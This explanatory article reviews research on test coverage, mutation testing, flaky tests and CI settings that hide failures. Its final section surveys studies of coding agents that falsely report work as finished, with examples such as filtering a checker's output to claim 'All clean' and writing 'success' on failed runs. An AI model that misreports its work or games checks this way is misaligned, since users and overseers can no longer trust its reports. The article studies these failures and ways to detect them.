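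In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović and colleagues examined 14.7 million mutants from 662,584 code changes and compared the affected files with files where developers saw only coverage. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more they edited its tests (rank correlation 0.9). With coverage alone, the correlation was weakly negative (−0.24). New mutants were also less likely to survive in files that had already had many. But projects chose whether to use mutation testing, so teams that already cared more about tests may account for some of the difference.

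The researchers also checked 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google had fixed. For 70% of them, at least one mutant in the affected lines passed the faulty version's tests but failed the tests that came with the fix. If the original developer had seen that mutant and written a test for it, the test might have exposed the bug. According to the researchers, existing tests already covered the changes that introduced these bugs, so a coverage report would not have flagged them.

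The 70% is probably higher than the everyday system would achieve, because this analysis tried every available mutant on each line instead of one. A warning also helps only if a developer acts on it. The researchers inspected 50 of the bugs that no mutant matched and found 23 for which no obvious kind of mutant would have helped, including some that involved subtle configuration changes. Mutation testing can show that no test checks the 10,000 boundary, but it can't show that the shop meant the boundary to be 5,000.

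Mutation testing also misses some padded coverage. Tests of trivial code can kill every mutant in that code. Google's system creates mutants only in lines that tests run, so it can't expose an untested file that somebody has excluded from the coverage count.

### Choosing which untested lines matter

In 2019 Ivanković and colleagues hid the coverage display in about 29,000 randomly chosen code reviews at Google and compared them with a similar number of ordinary reviews. They found no evidence that showing coverage raised it, but the display did save time. In the large majority of reviews, where nobody opened the detailed coverage log, the median reviewer spent 584 seconds with the display and 658 without it. The median change already had more than 90% coverage when its review began, which left little room for improvement. A less thoroughly tested project might benefit more.

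Productive Coverage comments only on the untested lines that most seem to need a test. It splits each line into names and short runs of words, then looks up how well Google's developers test similar code. Its score multiplies a measure of how often tests run that code by a measure of how often they catch small faults deliberately added to it, called mutants. Tests without assertions therefore do little to make code look well tested. The tool also accounts for how much processor time similar code uses in production, and it ignores lines that developers seldom test, such as those that write to a log.

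Google showed developers 554,067 of these comments. By the end of the review, coverage of the line had improved for 8% of the comments that the system generated but kept hidden, 12% of the shown comments that got no response, and more than 50% of those that got a positive response. The 50% isn't a fair measure of the tool's effect, because "positive" includes a reviewer clicking "Please fix". About 10% of the shown comments got a positive response, so coverage improved for roughly 16% of all shown comments, about twice the rate for hidden ones.

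Few organizations could copy this system, which relies on Google's enormous codebase, its mutation results and its records of running software. It may also perpetuate bad habits. If developers everywhere neglect a certain kind of error handling, the system will tend to treat that code as not worth testing.

A human reviewer can notice a test without assertions, a new exclusion or a lower coverage minimum without such data, provided it is in the change under review. Van Deursen regards coverage mainly as a tool for this kind of review. Sterk found that coverage was more likely to improve when a pull request comment mentioned it, though reviewers may mention it mostly when the gap is easy to fix. Review takes time, and a tired reviewer can approve a useless test.

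### The case for a crude target

Even critics of coverage targets take low coverage seriously. Fowler calls coverage below about half a sign of trouble. Poorly tested projects are common. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) tried to measure coverage in 599 projects, obtained results for 310, and rated testing as "low" or "very low" in 68.4% of those it could assess.

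A modest minimum would expose this neglect with little downside. Shore advises teams that write tests first not to measure coverage at all, but mentions in a postscript a team that used it to turn around an old codebase. Developers on a poorly tested project also have less reason to pad coverage, since they probably still have plenty of important code that is easy to test. The temptation to pad should grow as the target rises and only lines that are hard to test remain. This favours a low minimum, with mutation testing or review to check the tests, over a demand for 95% coverage.

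### Do AI-written tests raise coverage more than they catch bugs?

A team that keeps AI-written tests only when they raise coverage may get tests that do little else. Meta's TestGen-LLM accepts a test if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage, according to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026). A test that calls the code but asserts nothing could meet all three conditions. A later Meta system, ACH, is designed to generate tests that catch particular mutants, which are copies of the code with deliberate faults. *RM -RF* (2026) reports that engineers accepted many ACH tests that improved the mutation score without adding line coverage. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) found some test suites with 100% coverage and a mutation score of only 4%, though these are extreme cases.

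In real projects, tests written by agents often don't even raise coverage. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral et al., 2026) measured coverage of the added lines with and without the agents' test changes. Coverage rose by an average of 15.6 percentage points in Java and 9.6 in Python, but only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones showed any gain. In 42.2% of the Java requests, the existing tests already covered every added line, so coverage could not rise. In Python, about three quarters of the requests without a gain added new tests that missed the agent's new lines.

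Two studies of assertions in agents' tests seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Banik and colleagues found that 80.2% of 86,156 test-file changes by agents contained weak checks or none. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, classed 85.37% of agents' assertions as strong, close to the 88.1% for people. A test with no assertions counts against the agent in the first study but doesn't affect the second. Banik and colleagues also looked only at added lines, so an edit to a file full of good assertions could count as having none. Among newly created files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Those agents date from December 2024 to July 2025.

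*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) made a better comparison with human work, using 114,134 merged Java pull requests to compare those with and without agents inside the same projects. New tests from pull requests that involved agents had 1.71 times the odds of checking a result, and the study detected no difference in how well the two groups covered their changes to the product. But agents use mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of a program, more often. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of others. A test that replaces too much of the program can pass even if the real parts don't work together.

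None of these figures directly measures whether the tests catch bugs. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, put old bugs back into the code and ran the test that had accompanied each fix. Tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written while building a real tool caught 96.6% of the bugs, compared with 97.7% for the human-written tests of Django and 95.4% for those of Pandas, two large Python projects. Claude's tests also killed a similar share of mutants. The main comparison includes only one AI-written tool, and it can't reveal untested behaviour. Still, it is good evidence against the idea that AI-written tests generally check very little.

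Tests written by models can still leave behaviour untested. Shi and colleagues examined 14,320 tests that four models had written for complex Java functions. The tests included missing values in only 34.8% of relevant cases and negative numbers in 23.8%. The study did not compare them with tests written by people, but Jhanglani and colleagues found that agents' test files included a wider variety of unusual inputs than people's did.

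Coverage predicts bug detection better when a model writes its tests from correct code than from faulty code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, asked 11 models to write tests for 318 Java methods, each in a faulty and a corrected version. When the models worked from the corrected code, those with higher average branch coverage also caught more of the bugs (correlation 0.86), but coverage and bug detection were only weakly related among test suites from the same model. When the models worked from the faulty code, the relationship was weak in every comparison.

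The reason is that a model may treat the fault as the intended behaviour. One faulty method reported that two pieces of text with the same content were different, and the model wrote a test asserting that result. An agent that writes both the code and its tests could do the same with the gold rule. If it wrote "more than 10,000" by mistake and then a test asserting that a customer with exactly 10,000 is not gold, coverage would be 100%. Mutation testing wouldn't help either, because the mutant that changes `>` to `>=` is the correct program, and the test would kill it.

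## How do unreliable tests and ignored failures end up behind a green build?

A test with good assertions can still mislead people if it passes on one run and fails on the next. A team that keeps getting false alarms from such a flaky test needs a workaround, such as rerunning the test or telling the CI service to ignore it. But any workaround that stops false alarms from failing the build can also hide a real fault.

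### Why the same test passes and fails

Many flaky tests don't wait properly for something slow. Suppose the shop now gets its tax rate from an online service:

```
request_rate()                  # the answer arrives later
sleep(1)                        # wait one second
assert current_rate() == 0.08
```

The test passes if the service responds in 0.3 seconds but fails if a busy network delays the response to 1.2 seconds, even though nobody has changed the code. A better test would wait until the response arrives, up to some generous limit.

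*A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests* (Lam, Muşlu and colleagues, 2020) examined 134 flaky tests that Microsoft developers had fixed and found this cause in 78% of them. Two earlier studies of open-source projects had put it at 45% and 27%. Another common cause is concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time and occasionally finish in an unexpected order. It accounted for 8% of the fixes at Microsoft and for 20% and 17% in the open-source studies.

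Tests can also interfere with each other. If one test sets the tax rate to zero and doesn't restore it, any later test that uses the rate will get the wrong total. Both open-source studies traced 12% of their fixes to such problems, but Lam and colleagues found none at Microsoft, where the build system always runs a module's tests in alphabetical order. A fixed order only hides the fault, and a new test whose name comes early in the alphabet could still trigger a failure.

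Sometimes the cause lies outside the tests. Habchi, Haben and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 practitioners for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*, and 11 of them blamed things developers can't or shouldn't control, such as faulty memory chips or a phone that upgrades its operating system during a test. One described a project that was red for five days every month because its tests handled dates badly.

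Developers often can't make a flaky test fail when they want to study it. Lam and colleagues ran 637 known flaky tests 500 times each, and only 119 both passed and failed. A developer who can't reproduce a failure also can't tell whether a repair has worked. Many of the Microsoft repairs just lengthened a wait. The researchers experimented with five of these, and the longer wait had no effect on how often some of the tests failed.

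### How common are flaky tests?

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. Engineers were introducing flaky tests about as fast as they fixed them, so the rate stayed roughly constant.

When a test at Google went from passing to failing, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time, even though only about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result. The first figure is so much higher because a flaky test can switch between passing and failing many times, while a test that catches a lasting fault goes from pass to fail once and then keeps failing until somebody repairs the code. Some of the flaky tests' failures were not false alarms, because a flaky test sometimes fails when the code really is broken.

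*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) gives newer figures, based on about 4.9 million builds of 1,960 Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024. Developers reran 52,610 of these builds, not counting builds that ran again only because a maintainer had to approve them. In 67.73% of the rerun builds, at least one job both passed and failed on the same code. Flaky tests caused 65% of the flaky failures, and network problems caused about 16%.

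The 67.73% doesn't apply to all failed builds, because developers mostly rerun failures they already suspect are flaky. Known flaky builds make up 0.7% of all builds, but the true share is higher, because developers only discover that a build is flaky by rerunning it.

Lam and colleagues also cite a flakiness rate of about 4.6% of tests in five Microsoft projects. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) cites a study of Travis CI in which 18% of test suite runs failed and 13% of those failures were flaky, or about 2.3% of all runs. Because the studies variously count tests, runs and builds, their figures can't show whether flakiness has become more or less common since 2016.

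The number of flaky tests is also a poor guide to how much trouble they cause. One Microsoft project had 1,453 of them over its recorded history, but in July 2019 they affected 0.4% of its failed builds. Another had 176, and they affected 35.7%.

### What a retry removes and what it lets through

Suppose a project has 1,000 tests, and each fails in 0.1% of runs even though the software is fine. If these failures are independent, the chance that every test passes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of builds would be red with nothing wrong in the software. At Google's rate of 1.5%, fewer than one build in three million would be green.

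The obvious remedy is to try again. The next table shows what happens if a build counts as red only when every attempt fails. The last column follows a real but intermittent fault, which makes its test fail half the time:

| Attempts allowed | Falsely red builds, retrying only the failed tests | Falsely red builds, retrying the whole build | Chance that the real fault passes its test |
|---|---|---|---|
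| 1 | 63% | 63% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 40% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 25% | 87.5% |

Retrying only the failed tests works far better than repeating the whole build, which gives the other 999 tests another chance to fail. In this example, the second attempt prevents nearly all the false build failures. A third prevents one more per thousand builds, but it halves the chance of catching the real fault, from 25% to 12.5%.

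A third attempt is more useful for very flaky tests. A test that fails spuriously 30% of the time will still fail 9% of the time with two attempts and 2.7% with three. Retries never hide a fault that makes its test fail every time, but they do delay the failure report. Micco describes a 15-minute test at Google that counts as failing only after three failures in a row, so if somebody breaks the code, the team finds out after 45 minutes.

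The 63% figure assumes that tests fail independently, but *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2025) found that flaky tests often fail in clusters because they share a cause. If all 1,000 tests depended on one database that was down for 0.1% of builds, they would fail together and only 0.1% of builds would be red. With 20 independent groups of 50 tests, each failing in 0.1% of builds, about 2% of builds would be red. Shared causes therefore make false alarms less common, but they also make retries less effective, because the database may still be down a minute later.

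How much information a team loses by retrying tests depends on whether it records the failed attempts. Suppose the fault in the last column is present in ten builds, each allowing up to three attempts. There is a 26% chance that all ten builds will be green, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the test will pass on the first attempt in all ten. A log of first attempts would therefore almost certainly include at least one failure.

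GitHub keeps earlier attempts of a run, but they are easy to miss. When Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues collected data for their study of failing streaks, GitHub's interface returned only the last attempt of each run, so a failed run that somebody had rerun successfully looked like an ordinary success. The researchers had to fetch 204,106 earlier attempts separately.

### Rerun, quarantine, skip, delete or ignore

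A response to a flaky test can be sound maintenance or a way to suppress bad news. A team can tell which by checking whether someone has recorded the failure, whether anyone is responsible for dealing with it, whether the exemption expires, and whether the build status shows it.

| Response | Sound maintenance | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the test | The cause appears to be outside the code, and the failed attempt stays on record | Somebody repeats the run until it turns green |
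| Quarantine it (run it, but don't let it block changes) | An owner has a bug report and a deadline | The test stays in quarantine and nobody looks at its results |
| Skip it | It can't work in this environment, or the skip has a reason and an end date | The skip ends a failure that nobody has diagnosed |
| Delete it | The feature is gone, or a better test covers it | It was the only check on that behaviour |
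| Ignore its failures | The team has judged them harmless and written that down | People have simply stopped looking |

**Rerunning** suits problems with machines and networks. A rerun had cleared all 15 network failures that Ge and Zhang inspected. Developers are worse at recognizing flaky tests than at recognizing these problems. *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2020) found that 55% of the 8,384 restarted builds that had originally failed because of tests passed after the restart. When the original problem was a failure to install the product's libraries, more than 78% passed. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023) found that 55% of code reviews at OpenStack, a large open-source project, included at least one request to repeat a failed build, and that the repeat changed the outcome in 42% of cases.

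A second failure doesn't prove that the fault is real, either. Of Ge and Zhang's 35,634 flaky builds, 10,406 needed more than one rerun before the result changed. Ge and Zhang also inspected by hand 50 jobs that had failed ten automatic reruns in a row, and found that four were flaky. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* points out that some failures have nothing to do with the developer's change but still repeat on every rerun.

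Quarantine can meet most of the conditions for sound maintenance. When a test becomes too flaky, a Google tool automatically quarantines it and files a bug report. Micco warns that this "could easily mask a real race condition", a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order.

Microsoft's system, Flakes, puts a time limit on the exemption. It works as follows:

1. When a test fails, the build system runs it once more. If it passes, the build continues and Flakes treats the test as flaky.
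2. Flakes opens a bug report, or adds the test to an existing report if the error messages are similar.
3. It adds the test to a suppression file, with the error message, the code version and a link to the report. The file is under version control, so anyone can trace when the exemption began.
4. For 30 days by default, further failures of that test don't break the build.
5. When a developer closes the bug report, Flakes removes the test from the file. If the test turns out to be flaky again, Flakes opens a new report.

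Between May and August 2019, Flakes suppressed more than 218,000 failures in six projects. The developers seem to have taken its reports seriously, because the median report about a flaky test took seven days to close, the same as other bug reports. But in one project the median was 90 days, compared with 11 for other bugs. A 30-day limit exposes that kind of delay only if the failures block builds again when the limit expires.

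Even when a quarantined test has a bug report and a deadline, the green mark doesn't show that a failure was ignored. Practitioners disagree about whether this is acceptable. Four of the 14 people Habchi and colleagues interviewed used quarantine, and one of them called it dangerous "because then suddenly the number of tests goes down". Another interviewee rejected it, arguing that it moves the problem from the developer, who no longer sees the failure, to the user, who may run into the bug.

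Skipping a test loses more information than quarantining it, because a test that doesn't run produces no more results. Gallaba and colleagues found an extreme case in Orbeon Forms, an open-source project whose build failed 485 times in a row over 423 days. Several tests had been failing, and only about 10% of the commit messages in that period mentioned repairs. The build finally passed because it no longer ran the tests that were breaking it. Two commits earlier, a developer had written, "For now, don't run integration and database tests".

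Deleting a test at least leaves a record in the version history. In 5% of the Microsoft fixes, developers removed the test, in some cases because the product no longer supported the feature it tested. Four of Habchi and colleagues' interviewees would also delete a flaky test they couldn't repair. One said keeping such a test wasn't worth it. Deleting a test can be reasonable if nobody believes its results any more, but the team should know what it has stopped checking.

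Five of the 14 interviewees deliberately ignored the failures. Some thought a test that failed very rarely wasn't worth investigating. Others considered the test useful but had no time to repair it, and everyone on the team knew it was unreliable. Such shared knowledge works only in a small group. One interviewee recalled that it had been fine with a team of five, but as the company grew, people were constantly explaining to new colleagues which failures weren't real.

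Some teams try to keep flaky tests out of the suite. One of Habchi and colleagues' interviewees wanted a new test to pass a thousand times before it was added. This catches the flakiest tests, but one that fails on average once in a thousand runs still has a 37% chance of getting through. The team would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it.

### Learning to dismiss real failures

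If all the flaky failures behind Google's 84% had been false alarms, an engineer who dismissed every new failure without looking would have been right about five times out of six, but would have missed every real fault. Micco wrote that people at Google commonly ignored legitimate failures in flaky tests because so many failures were false, and that developers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that their code had caused it. He compared them to airline pilots who ignored an alarm after a history of false warnings. Mozilla's developers had similarly grown used to "random orange".

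Habchi and colleagues heard similar accounts. Five interviewees said that flaky tests undermined trust in the tests or the product, and one of them warned that people who get used to ignoring failures "will introduce real bugs". Others had noticed that developers added more flaky tests to a suite that was already unreliable. One interviewee's company scores each test on how likely it is to be flaky, and she liked that she could see a test was "90% flaky" and move on. If the score means that nine in ten of the test's failures are false, moving on every time also means ignoring the one in ten that is real.

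All of this is testimony from people who deal with flaky tests, and it doesn't measure how many real faults developers have let through. Build records show only that many failures go unattended. Gallaba and colleagues compared the logs of 10,816 broken builds and found that 67% repeated an earlier breakage in the same project. In one project, the same missing library broke 23 builds. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues cite a study by Shirakawa and colleagues that looked for tests that failed over several consecutive commits in 27 Python and Java projects. Only four projects had any, but these tests produced 42.9% of all test failures in the study, and the commits made while they were failing were rarely bug fixes.

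Dismissing flaky failures is risky because some of them are caused by bugs in the product. Suppose the shop's checkout page, like the test above, waits one second for the tax rate and then uses whatever rate it has. When the service is slow, the test fails, and a customer who buys something then pays the wrong tax. If a developer makes the test wait longer, the build will turn green, but the shop will still charge the wrong tax.

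About 12% of the Microsoft fixes changed the product's own code, either alone or together with the test, compared with 23% in one of the earlier open-source studies. These figures are only a rough guide to how often a flaky test points to a real bug. Developers sometimes change the product just to make it easier to test, and Lam and colleagues could examine only the 134 fixes, out of 1,040, that somebody had linked to a bug report. Real bugs that developers dismissed as flakiness wouldn't appear in the data.

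When Habchi and colleagues asked one interviewee how her team detected flaky tests, she said that they appeared at the customer's premises. After a customer complained about a bug, she ran the test for the faulty code many times and reproduced the failure. It came from a memory problem in the product, so the test had correctly detected a bug each time it failed.

### Failures that the settings hide

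Flaky tests tempt people to ignore red results, but a CI service can also report green when something has failed. Zampetti and colleagues (2020) catalogued 79 bad CI practices from interviews with 13 experts and more than 2,300 posts on Stack Overflow, a programming Q&A site. The practices range from how a team organizes its code to its working culture. The catalogue records what practitioners consider harmful, but measuring how often failures are hidden requires build records.

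Gallaba and colleagues examined 496,240 passing builds on Travis CI and found that 59,904 (12%) contained at least one failed job that developers had marked `allow_failure`. In a typical build of this kind, a quarter of the jobs had failed.

Like quarantine, this setting can be sound maintenance, as in rubycas-client, whose developers used it only temporarily. But a project called spreadsheet had the setting in its first configuration file and still had it five years later. Another 23 projects, with a median of 151 builds each, had it in every recorded build. The setting has no expiry date, so a temporary exemption stays in place until somebody remembers to remove it.

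The researchers also estimated that between 9% and 14% of all builds had a misleading status. They counted a passing build as misleading if it contained an ignored failure, and a broken build as misleading if the developers had apparently ignored it. The lower figure comes almost entirely from passing builds. The higher one depends on treating every breakage that lasted beyond the next build as ignored, even though a developer may have been working on a repair during that time. The lower figure is therefore safer, but even that includes cases like rubycas-client, where the developers knew what they were ignoring.

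Developers also build on code they know is broken. The build was failing at 18% of the points where a project's history split into several lines of work, and in 83% of those cases the next build failed too. In the GitHub Actions data from 2026, three quarters of failing runs came directly after another failing run of the same workflow, and developers added new commits during three fifths of the streaks with more than one failure.

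### Jobs that succeed without doing their work

Gallaba and colleagues could count ignored failures because Travis had recorded them. If a script discards an exit code, the CI service has no failure to record. Aïdasso and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of such failures at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company. They reasoned that a developer has little reason to rerun a successful job unless it didn't do what it was supposed to do.

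In 81 projects, developers had rerun 11% of the successful jobs, and reruns of these jobs made up 51% of all reruns. The median delay before a rerun was 11.4 minutes after a failure and 6.9 hours after an apparent success. Nearly a third of the reruns after an apparent success came more than two days later. The long delays would make sense if people noticed the problem only when something was missing, such as a new version that never appeared in production.

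The 11% is an indirect measure of silent failures, because the researchers inferred the reason for the reruns from interviews and didn't check each job. In their statistical model, the strongest predictor was how often the same developer had recently rerun other jobs, so habit may explain part of the figure. The figure also leaves out silent failures that nobody noticed, since those wouldn't have led to a rerun.

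Of the 92 public problem reports they collected, 17 involved ignored exit codes, 26 concerned files that a job should have saved or fetched, such as test reports, and 21 concerned caches, which store files for reuse between jobs. In seven reports, the CI service had skipped some or all of the job's script and still marked the job as successful. One user described searching for the cause for weeks. The logs often don't help, because a step that fails silently may print no error.

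Several layers of software can hide that checks never ran. The release gate that Jeon describes reported a pass for checks that had not run. The script that should have filled the database had caught the error, printed a warning and carried on. Every later step also did what its programmer had intended, and the result was a pass despite the missing database. The gate finished quickly because half its work was missing, and a fast green build seldom makes anyone suspicious.

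### A package that cheats on purpose

In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. A programmer then published a parody for software developers, an npm package called *volkswagen*, which ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates to 7 October 2015. According to its npm description, the package checks whether it is on a CI server and, if so, makes failing tests pass. It also comes with an "evergreen" build badge.

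The parody's trick is easy because CI services usually set a variable named `CI`, which any program can check. There are also honest reasons to check. Jeon's repaired gate uses a similar check to apply its strict rules on the CI server but not on developers' own machines, where some databases may be missing. The parody uses the same information to be lenient on the CI server, where other people rely on the result.

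A team can find out that something is wrong without knowing which of these problems it has. Jeon recommends testing a gate with an input in which every case fails, because an input in which everything succeeds can't expose a rule that passes when there is nothing to check. Similarly, a developer can add an always-failing test to a trial branch of an ordinary build and see whether the status turns red. If it stays green, the cause could be a lost exit code, a job that is allowed to fail, a skipped script or a package like volkswagen. The developer has to repeat this for each job, since one may report failures correctly while another loses them.

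## How often do coding agents wrongly report that work is finished?

A CI service can show a green mark even after a failure, but it determines the result separately from the developer who wrote the code. A coding agent usually reports on its own work. Developers who delegate a task often don't follow each step, and some accept the result with little review of the code. Agents that resume a long task in a new session also rely on notes from earlier sessions, so they may build on a false statement that nobody caught.

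### A failed task and a false report

An agent can succeed at a task and still describe it wrongly, and it can also describe a failure accurately. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that correctly added four files to a to-do list but reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it was 10.

In another of their cases, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a mock client instead of the real program, then told the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. If the agent had said that the plugin started with the mock but hadn't been tested in the real program, its report would have been accurate, even though the task was still unfinished. The failure rate on a set of tasks therefore doesn't show how often agents misreport their work.

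### Unfaithful claims in 435 reports

Yang and colleagues randomly selected 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public GitHub projects. They took one work report from each session that had one. After they removed reports that were out of scope or hard to classify, 435 remained.

One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and a second researcher checked the results. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

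They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of those, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is about 33% to 42%.

The share of individual claims that were unfaithful is lower, at about 21% (484 of 2,356), as implied by Yang and colleagues' detector results. The results also imply that most reports had no unfaithful claims and that roughly 70% of the unfaithful claims came from the 57 reports with three or more.

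The 37.24% also includes reports with errors such as a wrong file count or a mistaken technical explanation, so it isn't the share of reports that wrongly announced finished work. It may also miss some unfaithful reports, because the researchers kept reports in the total even when they couldn't determine whether some of their claims were true.

The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs, and they may not be typical. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which also used SWE-chat, found that Anthropic's Claude models accounted for 94.9% of the responses labelled with a model. The rate may be different for other companies' agents.

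### What the agents got wrong

To study the kinds of mistakes agents make, Yang and colleagues assembled a second set of claims. They started with 1,221 misreports that Tang and colleagues had identified, and kept those where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They were able to classify 339 claims:

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
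| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent changed one form and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line that showed only that the check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without isolating it as the cause |
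| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported a new fix "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older revision |

The numbers add up to more than 339 because some claims fit two categories. The last example has the same fault as Bitcoin Core's badge, which showed a real result for the wrong version of the code.

The largest category includes three kinds of overstatement. In 110 claims, the agent had left out a required part of the work. In 71, the agent promised behaviour under some condition that its code didn't handle. In the other 56, it treated a real edit or a narrow check as proof of a broader result. (Two claims counted as more than one kind.)

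Yang and colleagues' main example is of the third kind. A user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent examined the routine and found that it discarded any group of database commands that began with a comment. Every group began with one, so the routine created nothing. The agent had made the edit it described but had never checked that the tables existed.

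The 339 claims can't show how often agents misreport their work. Yang and colleagues selected each one because an agent had admitted a problem, so the set contains no accurate claims for comparison and could look the same whether agents misreported one claim in five or one in a thousand.

The selection may also distort the mix of mistakes. A developer who restarts the server soon finds out that a fix doesn't work, but may never question an explanation of why a recording was silent. Multiplying 37.24% by 69.3% therefore wouldn't give the rate of false completion reports.

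However, Yang and colleagues could measure what happened after users challenged these claims. In the cases they could trace, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.57), not counting the time before users replied. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. Some were probably annoyed that the software still didn't work, regardless of what the agent had reported.

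### A detector for unfaithful claims

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to look for unfaithful claims. Guided by the four categories, it picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares each with the records that preceded the report. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

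| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims it found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of its alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

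Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. Because faithful claims were easier to classify, the 93.06% somewhat overstates how well the detector catches unfaithful claims. The percentages imply that FaithDetector missed 63 of the 484 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 42 faithful ones, while the baseline missed 195 and wrongly flagged 78.

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. The code used a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the false claim and the baseline didn't. But FaithDetector also flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed. The researchers accepted that claim because the command normally creates the file.

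The test treats the researchers' own judgments as correct, and it can't show how much of the improvement came from the four categories. FaithDetector also needs the agent's records, so a developer who has only the final report can't use it.

### Why other studies report different rates

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had five models build or improve AI agents, and audited the models' final reports on two of the three task types. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers counted a report as unsupported only if the model's own actions, files or feedback contradicted it.

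The records contradicted 9 of the 61 reports, or 15%. All nine were among the 40 reports that claimed completion, or 23% of them. The other 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run.

Failed tasks were much more common than false reports. When the models had to build an agent from scratch, their agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on cases the models hadn't seen. Wang and colleagues didn't count a low score as evidence of a false report, because a model may accurately report that its agent passed the practice cases.

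For a third type of task, adding features to existing agents, they audited the finished agents instead of the models' reports. In 13 of 33 deliveries, the finished agent claimed at least one outcome that its logs or other records contradicted.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the actual results on two benchmarks. The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service and checks whether the agent left the system in the right state. Advani analysed 9,876 runs by eight models: GPT-5.2, GLM-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

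The agents failed in 1,730 of those runs, and in 616 of these failures (36%) they reported success in their closing message. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. But false reports of success occurred in only 6% of all runs, because the agents usually completed the task.

Advani classified the closing messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been". A person checked 200 of the messages and agreed with 91.5% of the labels. But the method could count an agent as falsely reporting that its work was finished when it had truthfully reported one completed step and failed at another.

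False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. This independent checking may have reduced false claims, but only the telecom tasks allowed it, and they may have differed in other ways.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents carry out tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. The agents ran on older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder). They could end a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, which is close to a simple completion signal. Two of the four agent designs wrote a status 2,602 times in all, and it was always "success", so their status was as uninformative as the volkswagen package's "evergreen" badge.

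The other two designs sometimes wrote "fail". They wrote "success" wrongly 1,425 times, which gives very different percentages depending on the denominator:

| Denominator | Runs | Wrong "success" as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs in which the agent wrote a status | 1,879 | 76% |
| All runs in which the agent wrote "success" | 2,014 | 71% |
| All runs by these two designs | 3,510 | 41% |

Someone deciding whether to trust a "success" status needs the second figure. The published totals also imply that all 454 "fail" statuses were correct. In both this study and AgentSWE, agents' reports of failure were much more reliable than their reports of success.

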